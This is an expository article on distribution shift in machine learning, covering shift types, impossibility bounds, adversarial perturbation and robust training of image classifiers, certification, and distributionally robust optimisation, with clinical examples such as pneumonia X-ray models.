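# Predicting under distribution shift: adversarial and low-rank models of how inputs change

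## What distribution shift is and why a guarantee needs an assumption about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a predictive model was trained on and the data it is later used on. People usually test a model by training it on some of the collected examples and counting its errors on the rest. That count predicts future errors well as long as future cases come from the same source in the same proportions, but often they don't. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs may be given paintings, or a diagnostic model trained in one hospital may be used in another.

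Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give an example of the hospital case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5.) Its AUC on Indiana patients was 0.756, but only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so a drop of that size could be due to chance.

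### The terms, on one example

Call the X-ray the input $X$ and the presence or absence of pneumonia the label $Y$. The training distribution $P$ gives the probability of every combination of input and label at the hospital that supplied the training data, and the deployment distribution $Q$ does the same for the hospital where the model ends up. Each hospital is an environment, meaning one source of data with its own distribution. A predictor $f$ turns an input into a prediction, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores that prediction against the truth, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss under a stated distribution:

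$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is the error rate. AUC isn't strictly a risk, because it compares pairs of patients. Held-out data give an estimate of $R_P(f)$, but the hospital about to buy the model cares about $R_Q(f)$, and before deployment it usually has few or no labels from which to estimate that.

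Most modern predictors work in two stages. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) write these as a feature extractor followed by a prediction head. The extractor turns the input into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $d$ numbers, called the representation, and the head computes the prediction from that vector alone. Zech and colleagues added a layer of 15 numbers near the end of their network, so $d=15$ in their case. Even if a new scanner alters every pixel of an image, it may move the representation in only one or two ways, and whether it does matters a good deal.

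Part of a model's lower score at a new hospital can come from patients who are harder to predict, rather than from shift. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) moved models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, between intensive-care datasets. One type of network scored 0.748 when trained and tested on Swiss data, but the Swiss-trained version scored 0.610 on eICU, an American dataset from many hospitals. The same type of network scored only 0.702 when trained and tested on eICU. So about 0.046 of the 0.138 drop would have occurred even with a model trained on eICU, and about 0.092 came from training on the Swiss data instead.

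### Kinds of shift

Three kinds of shift have standard names, based on which part of the distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change while the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same. Under concept shift, the distribution of labels given inputs changes.

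Data from real hospitals show signs of all of these shifts at once. Tranchellini and colleagues compared 48 clinical measurements across three cohorts and found that 18 to 29 of the measurements, depending on the pair of cohorts, differed strongly in distribution, which is a change in the inputs. In the X-ray study, 34.2% of Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH, which is a change in the labels. Different text-processing programs extracted labels from the NIH and Mount Sinai reports, while curators in Indiana labelled by hand. The same film could plausibly have received different labels at different sites, which would be concept shift.

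The three kinds of shift overlap. Suppose a certain shadow on the film is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without. By Bayes' rule, a film with that shadow indicates pneumonia with probability 84% where the prevalence is 34.2%, and with probability 11% where it is 1.2%. Only the frequency of the disease differs, yet the distribution of labels given inputs changes substantially. Label shift therefore normally breaks the covariate-shift assumption. Knowing the new prevalence is enough to correct for label shift, but not for an arbitrary concept shift.

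### Why low training risk is not enough

Suppose the training hospital treats only adults, and 40% of the films at the new hospital come from children. Let $A$ be the set of children's films, so $P(A) = 0$ and $Q(A) = 0.4$. Now imagine two possible worlds in which every adult film has the same label, pneumonia or no pneumonia, but every child's film has the opposite label.

The training data are identical in the two worlds, because they contain no children. Any learning method therefore produces the same predictor $f$ in both. On each child's film $f$ is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds, $R_{Q_1}(f)$ and $R_{Q_2}(f)$, satisfy

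$$R_{Q_1}(f)+R_{Q_2}(f)\;\ge\;Q(A)=0.4,$$

and in at least one of the worlds the error rate is 20% or more. If the training inputs and the deployment inputs do not overlap at all, then $Q(A)=1$ and the figure is 50%, which a coin achieves. It makes no difference that the training risk was zero, or that the training set had a billion films in it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general form of this proof.

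A radiologist would dismiss the second world, in which the signs of pneumonia reverse at the age of eighteen, because pneumonia in a ten-year-old looks a lot like pneumonia in an adult. But that is knowledge about how $Q$ relates to $P$, and it is not in the training data. A predictor may still do well on children, but the training data alone cannot guarantee that it will.

Some weaker remedies also fail here. Collecting unlabelled films from the new hospital does not help, since the films are the same in both worlds and only the labels differ. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, because within each world a single rule assigns the labels in training and in deployment. Nor does assuming that some classifier does well at both hospitals, since each world has one that is perfect at both. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves results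 of this kind for any algorithm without labelled deployment data. Learning can fail unless the input distributions are similar and some classifier in the chosen class does well on both, and assuming covariate shift cannot replace either condition. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that the covariate shift assumption is redundant once the other two conditions hold.

When those two conditions do hold, there is a positive result to match, which Zhao also sets out. For yes-or-no classification and any classifier $h$ in the class,

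$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,D(P_X,Q_X)+\lambda^*.$$

Here $D$ measures how much the disagreement between pairs of classifiers in the class differs between the two sets of inputs, and $\lambda^*$ is the smallest sum of training and deployment risk that a single classifier in the class achieves. We can estimate $D$ from unlabelled films from both hospitals, but estimating $\lambda^*$ requires the missing labels from the new hospital, so in practice we have to assume that $\lambda^*$ is small.

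A different pair of assumptions gives a simpler promise. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to estimate a clinical model's risk at a new hospital before anyone deploys it there. Among their assumptions are covariate shift and a bound on the density ratio: no type of patient is more than $C$ times as common at the new hospital as at the old one. Writing $w(x)$ for that ratio, the two together give

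$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_P[\,w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,]\;\le\;C\,R_P(f).$$

With a training error of 2% and $C=5$, the deployment error is at most 10%. This guarantee does not apply to the children's films, because the ratio is infinite for them.

Ulichney and Coston also point out that nobody can test the covariate-shift assumption directly from the data they suppose available, because those data include no outcomes from the new hospital. The assumption is not a safe default. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* describes models that mostly did worse away from their home site, and reweighting the patients to correct for covariate shift brought little improvement. The inputs did differ between the sites, but most of the loss presumably had another cause. Ben David and colleagues had already shown that reweighting can do harm, since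 two tasks can have indistinguishable training data even though reweighting greatly helps in one and ruins the result in the other.

### Choosing a shift set

Every guarantee of this kind has a common form. One writes down a shift set $\mathcal{Q}$, the collection of deployment distributions that the guarantee should cover, and bounds the largest risk over it:

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f).$$

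The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value or, if no value is largest, the limit that the values approach. Training a predictor to make this quantity small is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Liu and colleagues note that different choices of the set yield different methods. The density-ratio assumption above is one choice, and adversarial and low-rank models of shift give two others. Stating these two models requires three notions from linear algebra.

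A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a vector. If a shift changes a representation by $(3,4,0)$, the Euclidean norm of that change is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, while the maximum norm, which counts only the largest coordinate in absolute value, is 4. A subspace is the set of points reachable from the origin by adding multiples of a few fixed directions. One direction gives a line, two independent directions give a plane, and $k$ independent directions give a $k$-dimensional subspace of the full $d$-dimensional space. The rank of a collection of changes is the smallest number of directions that can produce every change in this way. If three hospitals shift the representation by $(1,2,0)$, $(2,4,0)$ and $(-3,-6,0)$, the collection has rank one, since all three changes are multiples of the first.

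A shift can change many coordinates and still have low rank, so counting the affected variables is not enough to determine its rank. Tranchellini and colleagues found that up to 29 of 48 measurements differ between cohorts, but if those 29 rose and fell together in fixed proportion, the change would have rank one.

An adversarial model limits the size of the change but not its direction. The shift set contains everything within some distance of the training data. This distance is a norm if the adversary alters single inputs, or a distance between distributions if it alters the population. The adversarial shift is the member of the set on which the given predictor does worst, and the adversary picks it after seeing the predictor.

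A low-rank model instead restricts the directions of the shift and may leave its size free. The representation can move only within a shift subspace $U$ of $k$ dimensions, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. Because $U$ is fixed before the designer chooses the predictor, a designer who knows $U$ can look for a predictor whose output does not depend on position along $U$. An adversary with a size budget can always choose a shift in response to the predictor. An analyst can still consider the worst shift within $U$, so "adversarial" refers to which shifts the model allows, not how cautious the analyst is.

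The X-ray study gives some reason to take the low-rank model seriously. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the film alone, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test films. Hospital identity was also enough to distort the results. A network trained on pooled data from the two hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test films, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. A rule that ignored the films and ranked patients by their hospital's prevalence scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The hospital signal shows that some direction in the representation separates the hospitals, but the representation may also have shifted along many other directions.

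Choosing the size of the shift set involves a trade-off. A larger set covers more possible shifts but gives a weaker guarantee, because enlarging the set can never lower the largest risk over it. In the density-ratio example with a training error of 2%, $C=1$ allows no shift and guarantees an error of at most 2%, $C=5$ guarantees at most 10%, and $C=50$ guarantees at most 100%, which is true of every classifier. A smaller set gives a tighter bound, but the actual shift is more likely to fall outside the set. If some type of patient turns out to be eight times as common, for example, the 10% guarantee for $C=5$ no longer applies. Zhao makes the same point about the extremes, where too large a family of environments makes the goal impossible and too narrow a family can miss the shift that matters.

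The adversarial and low-rank models are harder to compare, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other. The adversarial set includes small changes in arbitrary directions, which are usually outside the low-rank set, while the low-rank set includes changes along $U$ that are too large for the adversarial set. Finding out which model gives useful guarantees that also hold on real data requires testing.

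### The 2016 programme and later divisions of the field

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, described an early AI safety project that combined several of these ideas. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had recommended $255,160 for it. Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that existing methods handle a single specified set of test conditions, and that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed. He first proposed to use minimax optimisation, which minimises the largest risk, to learn models suited to any target distribution within a "safe" family. This is essentially the shift-set problem. The second part of the project concerned latent-variable models, which try to recover the hidden process behind the observed outputs. These models rely on structure, as the low-rank idea does, though the project's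 abstract does not mention subspaces or rank. The third part was to test the assumptions while the system runs and to trigger a reasonable fallback when they fail. One of the first papers from the project dealt with systems that either answer correctly or abstain.

Some assumptions about distribution shift can be tested. In the setting of *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), a learner receives labelled training samples and unlabelled deployment samples and runs a test on them. If the samples pass, its classifier must have low deployment error, and the test must pass with high probability whenever the two input distributions are equal. This removes the need to assume in advance that the input distributions are similar. An assumption about the deployment labels is still necessary, because the test doesn't use those labels and so can't detect a change in how inputs are labelled.

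Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, divide existing approaches to shift into invariance-based and adversarial ones. Invariance-based methods assume that the shift affects only a "sub-space" of the data distribution, and covariate shift is their first example. They use "sub-space" more loosely than linear algebra does, so low-rank shift in the sense above is one case of this assumption. They remark that the worst-case perturbations in adversarial methods might be too conservative for many real applications. *Beyond reweighting* similarly reports that, in large replication projects, worst-case approaches tended to be overly pessimistic and corrections for observed covariates were often insufficient. Both works argue for their own alternative based on random dense shift, in which many small random changes affect every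 part of the distribution without being aimed at any predictor.

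## Adversarial shift in single inputs

In the simplest adversarial model of shift, an adversary changes each test input separately and slightly to make the predictor err, without changing the input's true label. Most work on this model concerns image classifiers, because researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make an accurate network misclassify almost any picture.

The adversary has a budget $\varepsilon$ and may replace an input $x$ by $x+\delta$ as long as $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm. The usual norms belong to the family $\|\delta\|_p=(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. The Euclidean norm is the case $p=2$, written $\ell_2$, and the maximum norm is the limit for large $p$, written $\ell_\infty$. Image files commonly record brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every number in the image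 by up to eight steps. The adversarial risk of a predictor $f$ is

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\Big].$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the adversary chooses a separate $\delta$ for every input. The shift set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution reachable from $P$ by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$ and keeping its label, and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the largest risk over that set. With the 0-or-1 loss, $1-R_\varepsilon(f)$ is the robust accuracy. It can't exceed the clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unchanged inputs, because the adversary can choose $\delta=0$. One can also let the adversary move the representation $\phi(x)$ instead of the input.

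Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe a second measure, the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The two measures are related, since a correctly classified input stays correctly classified under every attack within the budget exactly when its smallest such perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$.

### Why many tiny changes add up

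For a linear predictor one can work out the worst perturbation by hand. Let the score be $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$. A perturbation changes it by $w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget each term of that sum is at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the adversary reaches all of these limits at once by setting $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. The largest possible change is therefore $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. In general

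$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1,$$

where $\|w\|_q$ is called the dual norm. The dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the plain sum of absolute values, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

A hypothetical linear pneumonia detector reads a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 grey pixels (50,176 in all) and gives each pixel a weight of either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. Its score is the log-odds of pneumonia, and one X-ray scores 2.94, a probability of 95%. With $\varepsilon=4/255$, the adversary can change each pixel by at most four steps out of 255, yet this can lower the score by $0.0157\times501.76\approx7.87$ and reduce the probability of pneumonia to 0.7%. Even a budget of about 1.5 steps would move the X-ray to the decision boundary.

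Random changes of the same size barely affect the score. If each pixel independently moves up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2\approx0.035$, which leaves the probability between about 94.8% and 95.2%. The adversarial change moves the score 224 times as far, where 224 is the square root of the number of pixels.

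Deep networks aren't linear, but they behave similarly. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that noise must have very large variance to fool most networks. The boundary between classes is far from a typical image in random directions, but for virtually any image there is some direction in which a boundary is close.

If the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the adversary reduces the margin $y\,s(x)$ to $y\,s(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q$, so training a linear predictor against the adversary penalises the dual norm of the weights. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, this penalty favours a few strong features over many weak ones. A detector that used only 100 pixels, with a weight of 0.224 on each, would have the same Euclidean norm as the one above, but the adversary could move its score by only 0.35.

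### Adversarial training

No such formula exists for a deep network, so adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation of each training image and then trains the network on the perturbed image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the settings of a leading recipe for a budget of 8/255:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and add to each one a random perturbation within the budget.
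2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. This says, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises it.
3. Cut back any pixel that has now moved more than 8/255 from its original value. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten moves.
4. Update the weights of the network so as to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and go on to the next batch.

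Researchers call the inner search projected gradient descent (PGD). Each move is the worst-case perturbation from the linear example, computed for a linear approximation of the network at the current image. Ten moves of 2/255 can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. In practice, Bartoldson and colleagues use a loss that balances performance on perturbed and ordinary images.

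With a ten-step search, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reduced the computation by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, followed by a short stage at full resolution with three steps.

The search can also miss the worst perturbation, because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. Adversarial training then lowers a loss that is smaller than the true adversarial loss. The search can miss the worst perturbation again when someone tests the finished model.

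### Failed attacks and certificates

One successful perturbation proves that a predictor is vulnerable at that input, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack may lower that limit.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, exists largely because of this problem. It runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on every model. A snapshot from late 2020 includes three published defences with robust accuracies of 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, and clean accuracies of about 89% or more. An ordinary undefended network also scored 0.00% robust accuracy. The three defences had presumably withstood weaker attacks when their developers tested them.

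The current leader's score may be unreliable for the same reason. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to adversarially trained networks that replaces an internal feature with its training average when the two are close. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, from 73.71% to 75.28% with nearly the same clean accuracy. But the operation has zero gradient for features close to their average, so attacks that follow gradients get no signal from those features. AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients, which makes the score more credible but does not prove it correct. The project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, invites attacks tailored to particular models, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

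A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The same documentation gives Cohen and colleagues (2019) as an example of work with provable guarantees. Their method, randomised smoothing, builds a new classifier $g$ out of any classifier $f$. To classify $x$, one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of $x$, runs $f$ on each, and takes the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class under the noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then the prediction of $g$ stays the same for every perturbation with Euclidean norm below

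$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the two values are $1.28$ and $-1.28$, so $r=0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

The proof asks how fast the lead of class A could possibly shrink. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Of all the classifiers that give class A a share of $p_A$ at $x$, the one that loses most from this move has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the share of A after the move is

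$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right).$$

In the example, the share is at least 74% after a move of 0.32 and at least 50% after a move of 0.64. The share of class B is at most 26% and 50% at those distances, so the two shares cannot be equal until the move reaches 0.64. The argument does not depend on the internal structure of $f$, so it works for a network of any size.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so practitioners estimate it from the noisy copies and use a lower confidence limit in the formula. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the 99.9% lower limit on $p_A$ is 0.9931, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 1.91. Each certificate therefore requires many runs of the network and still has a small chance of being wrong. For given probabilities, more noise increases the radius, but it also hides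 the image, which tends to lower $p_A$.

The share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$ is a lower limit on its robust accuracy (apart from sampling error), and its accuracy under attack on the same test set is an upper limit. The RobustBench scores below are all upper limits.

### Scores as of 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026. CIFAR-100 consists of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet consists of larger ones in 1,000 classes. The most robust model in each category uses the method of Amini and colleagues, and these models had the following scores.

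| Images | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These records are current, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Wang and colleagues reported a higher figure for ImageNet in January 2024. Their billion-parameter network, trained on more than a billion web images, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget. They measured this themselves, and the 62.12% model still heads the list that Bunzel collected.

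For comparison, the best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 snapshot reached 65.87% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the 2018 network that made PGD training standard reached 44.04%.

Newer work uses large pretrained models, and the results are weaker. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies 59.69% of ImageNet pictures correctly but only 1.15% under attack, according to *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026). Three ways of fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images raise accuracy under attack to 14–21% but lower accuracy on clean images to 35–49%. The paper's own method, a form of prompt tuning, scores 58.42% under attack and 65.96% on clean images, while the earlier prompt-tuning methods in the comparison score at most 22.4% under attack. Given what happened to earlier defences, independent researchers should try to break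 this one before anyone relies on it.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes part of the lost accuracy to fine-tuning on data and objectives unlike those used to pretrain CLIP, and claims that staying close to the original ones preserves more accuracy. The timing of adversarial training also seems to matter for models that answer questions about images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) tried adversarial training on LLaVA, an open model of this kind. The model collapsed completely when it used an ordinary CLIP to process images, but became more robust when it used a CLIP that had been adversarially trained from the start. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 Vision less than that of LLaVA-1.5-13B, although Llama also started lower and so had less to lose.

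### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Robust models are less accurate on untouched images than ordinary models. Bunzel measured the gap by comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture. On average, the robust models lost 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 4.0 points at the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The ordinary accuracies come from published sources, so the training recipes differ too. Wang and colleagues made a cleaner but smaller comparison. In one of their ImageNet experiments, fine-tuning against a one-step attack gave 75.0% clean and 50.6% robust accuracy, while fine-tuning against a three-step attack gave 73.0% and 52.5%.

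Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued that such a loss of accuracy can be inherent in the task. A toy problem like theirs shows why. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Another 10,000 weak features each equal 0.03 times the label plus independent normal noise of variance 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

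Now give the adversary an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06. That is far too little to flip the strong feature, but enough to shift every weak feature from $0.03$ times the label to $-0.03$ times the label, so that the weak features of a positive example look exactly like those of a negative one. After the attack, 95% of positive examples have a positive strong feature and negative-looking weak ones. The same combination occurs in clean data too, in the 5% of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with high clean accuracy has to answer "negative" there, and then it is wrong about the attacked examples, which are 19 times as common. Working this through for both labels gives

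$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\text{clean error}.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. More training data can't help, because the limit holds even when the distribution is fully known.

Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) raised a different problem. Even where some predictor is both accurate and robust, adversarial training on a limited sample may fail to find it and may produce a less accurate predictor than ordinary training does. This loss of accuracy should shrink as data grow. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises the problem as adversarial training generalising poorly.

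Results on images give some support to the reply that scale reduces the loss of clean accuracy. The 2018 PGD network had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger network and 300 million synthetic images, and reached 93.68% and 73.71%. A fixed trade-off between the two accuracies would not allow both to rise. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. These gains also reflect better architectures and training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of data. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. It is unsettled whether the remaining gap is inherent, as in the toy problem, or would close with more data.

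Bartoldson and colleagues predict from fitted scaling trends that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. By their estimate, matching human performance through scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips. Human accuracy on the attacked images is also only about 90%, according to their small study, because in roughly a tenth of cases the perturbation changes the picture enough that the original label no longer fits. For those images, the assumption that labels stay fixed fails even within the allowed perturbation budget, and a model that labels them as people do is marked wrong.

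### Outside the ball

The set of perturbations within the budget is called a ball, and even a perfect certificate covers only that ball. If a new scanner brightens every pixel of a film by 10/255, a certificate for 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ does not apply, although a radiologist would hardly notice the change. Shifting a film sideways by one pixel can also exceed the budget if the film has a sharp edge. The children's films in the earlier example differ from every adult film by far more than the budget.

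The choice of norm matters as much as the budget. On the 50,176-pixel film, the certified $\ell_2$ radius of 0.64 covers any change with a total length up to 0.64. Spread evenly over all the pixels, a change of that length alters each one by only $0.64/224\approx0.0029$, less than one brightness step. Robustness sometimes extends to attacks outside the training budget. Wang and colleagues trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and still beat the previous records for $\ell_\infty$-trained models under $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks by about 14 and 13 points, respectively. They measured this for particular attacks, and the definition of adversarial risk doesn't guarantee it or robustness to natural shifts such as a change of hospital.

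Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust models on images far from their training data. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but their average had to be close to 50% because exactly one classifier in each pair agrees with any given answer. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

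## Adversarial shift of the whole distribution

A new hospital may see the same kinds of patient as the old one, but in different proportions. An adversary that alters each film separately cannot represent this shift, because the mix of patients stays the same. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) can instead give the adversary a budget $\rho$ for changing the distribution as a whole. The shift set is then a ball around $P$ that contains every $Q$ with $D(Q,P)\le\rho$, where $D$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. Some choices of $D$ let the adversary make existing cases more or less common, and others let it change the cases themselves. The worst risk over the ball also gives a guarantee for a finished predictor, even one that was not trained against the adversary.

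### Reweighting

Let $r(x,y)$ be the ratio of the density of $(x,y)$ under $Q$ to its density under $P$. These weights are never negative and average 1 under $P$, and the risk under $Q$ is $\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]$. An f-divergence measures how far the weights are from 1 by $\mathbb{E}_P[\psi(r)]$, where $\psi$ is convex and $\psi(1)=0$. Taking $\psi(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\psi(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe distributionally robust training as a game in which the adversary raises the weight of cases with a high loss and the learner then minimises the reweighted loss.

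For the chi-squared divergence the worst risk has a simple formula. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r\,\ell]=\mu+\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)(\ell-\mu)]\;\le\;\mu+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]}\;\sigma\;\le\;\mu+\sqrt{\rho\,\sigma^2}.$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1, and the first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches the bound with the weights $r=1+\sqrt{\rho}\,(\ell-\mu)/\sigma$ if none of them is negative. Otherwise the adversary can't use these weights, and the formula gives only an upper bound on the worst risk.

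If a pneumonia classifier has a 5% error rate, its 0-or-1 loss has variance $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$, so with a budget of 1 the worst error rate is $0.05+\sqrt{0.0475}\approx0.27$. The adversary achieves this by making the misclassified patients 5.36 times as common and all the others 0.77 times as common. The formula is exact here because both weights are positive, and it stays exact up to a budget of 19, where the worst error rate reaches 100%.

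The same budget allows different shifts under different divergences. With the KL divergence, the adversary's weights grow exponentially with the loss, and a budget of 0.5 is enough to raise a 5% error rate to about 38%.

### The worst subpopulation

A hospital can't learn much from a chi-squared budget of 1 about which patients the guarantee covers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure common in finance, has a budget that is easier to interpret. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) defines it so that no case may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common. The adversary puts the largest allowed weight on the cases with the highest losses, so the worst risk is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the data. For a classifier with error rate $e$, this risk is $e/\alpha$, or 100% if $e$ exceeds $\alpha$.

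With 5% error overall and $\alpha=0.2$, the worst error rate is 25%. This happens if the classifier is wrong about 5 of every 100 patients and all 5 belong to the same group of 20. Nobody has to know in advance which group that is, because the guarantee covers every group with at least a 20% share. The guarantee isn't useful for very small groups, because a group with a 5% share could consist entirely of errors.

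The density-ratio assumption with $C=5$ gave the same kind of bound earlier, but that ratio compared only inputs, so the bound also required covariate shift. Here the ratio compares input-label pairs, so the labels given an input may also change, within the same limit.

CVaR is also better for someone worried specifically about subpopulations. A group with a 20% share corresponds to weights of 5 inside the group and 0 outside, which has a chi-squared divergence of $1/0.2-1=4$. A chi-squared ball therefore needs a budget of 4 to cover all such groups, and at that budget the worst error rate is 49%, compared with 25% under CVaR. The ball is too large because it also contains distributions in which the misclassified patients are almost ten times as common.

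### Moving cases to new places

Reweighting cannot produce inputs that never occurred in training. If $P(A)=0$, then $Q(A)=0$ for every $Q$ in the ball, however large the budget. The shift set of a model trained on adults therefore excludes films of children, as well as films from a scanner that brightens every image. In practice the restriction is even tighter, because the adversary can reweight only the films in the training set.

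Zhai argues that this matters little for very large pretrained models, because their training sets contain almost everything and people usually fine-tune them before using them on a new distribution. The argument is much weaker for a diagnostic model trained at one hospital.

Transport distances allow new inputs. Imagine $P$ as a pile of earth that someone has to reshape into $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which the earth has to travel:

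$$W(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim\pi}\,\|Z'-Z\|.$$

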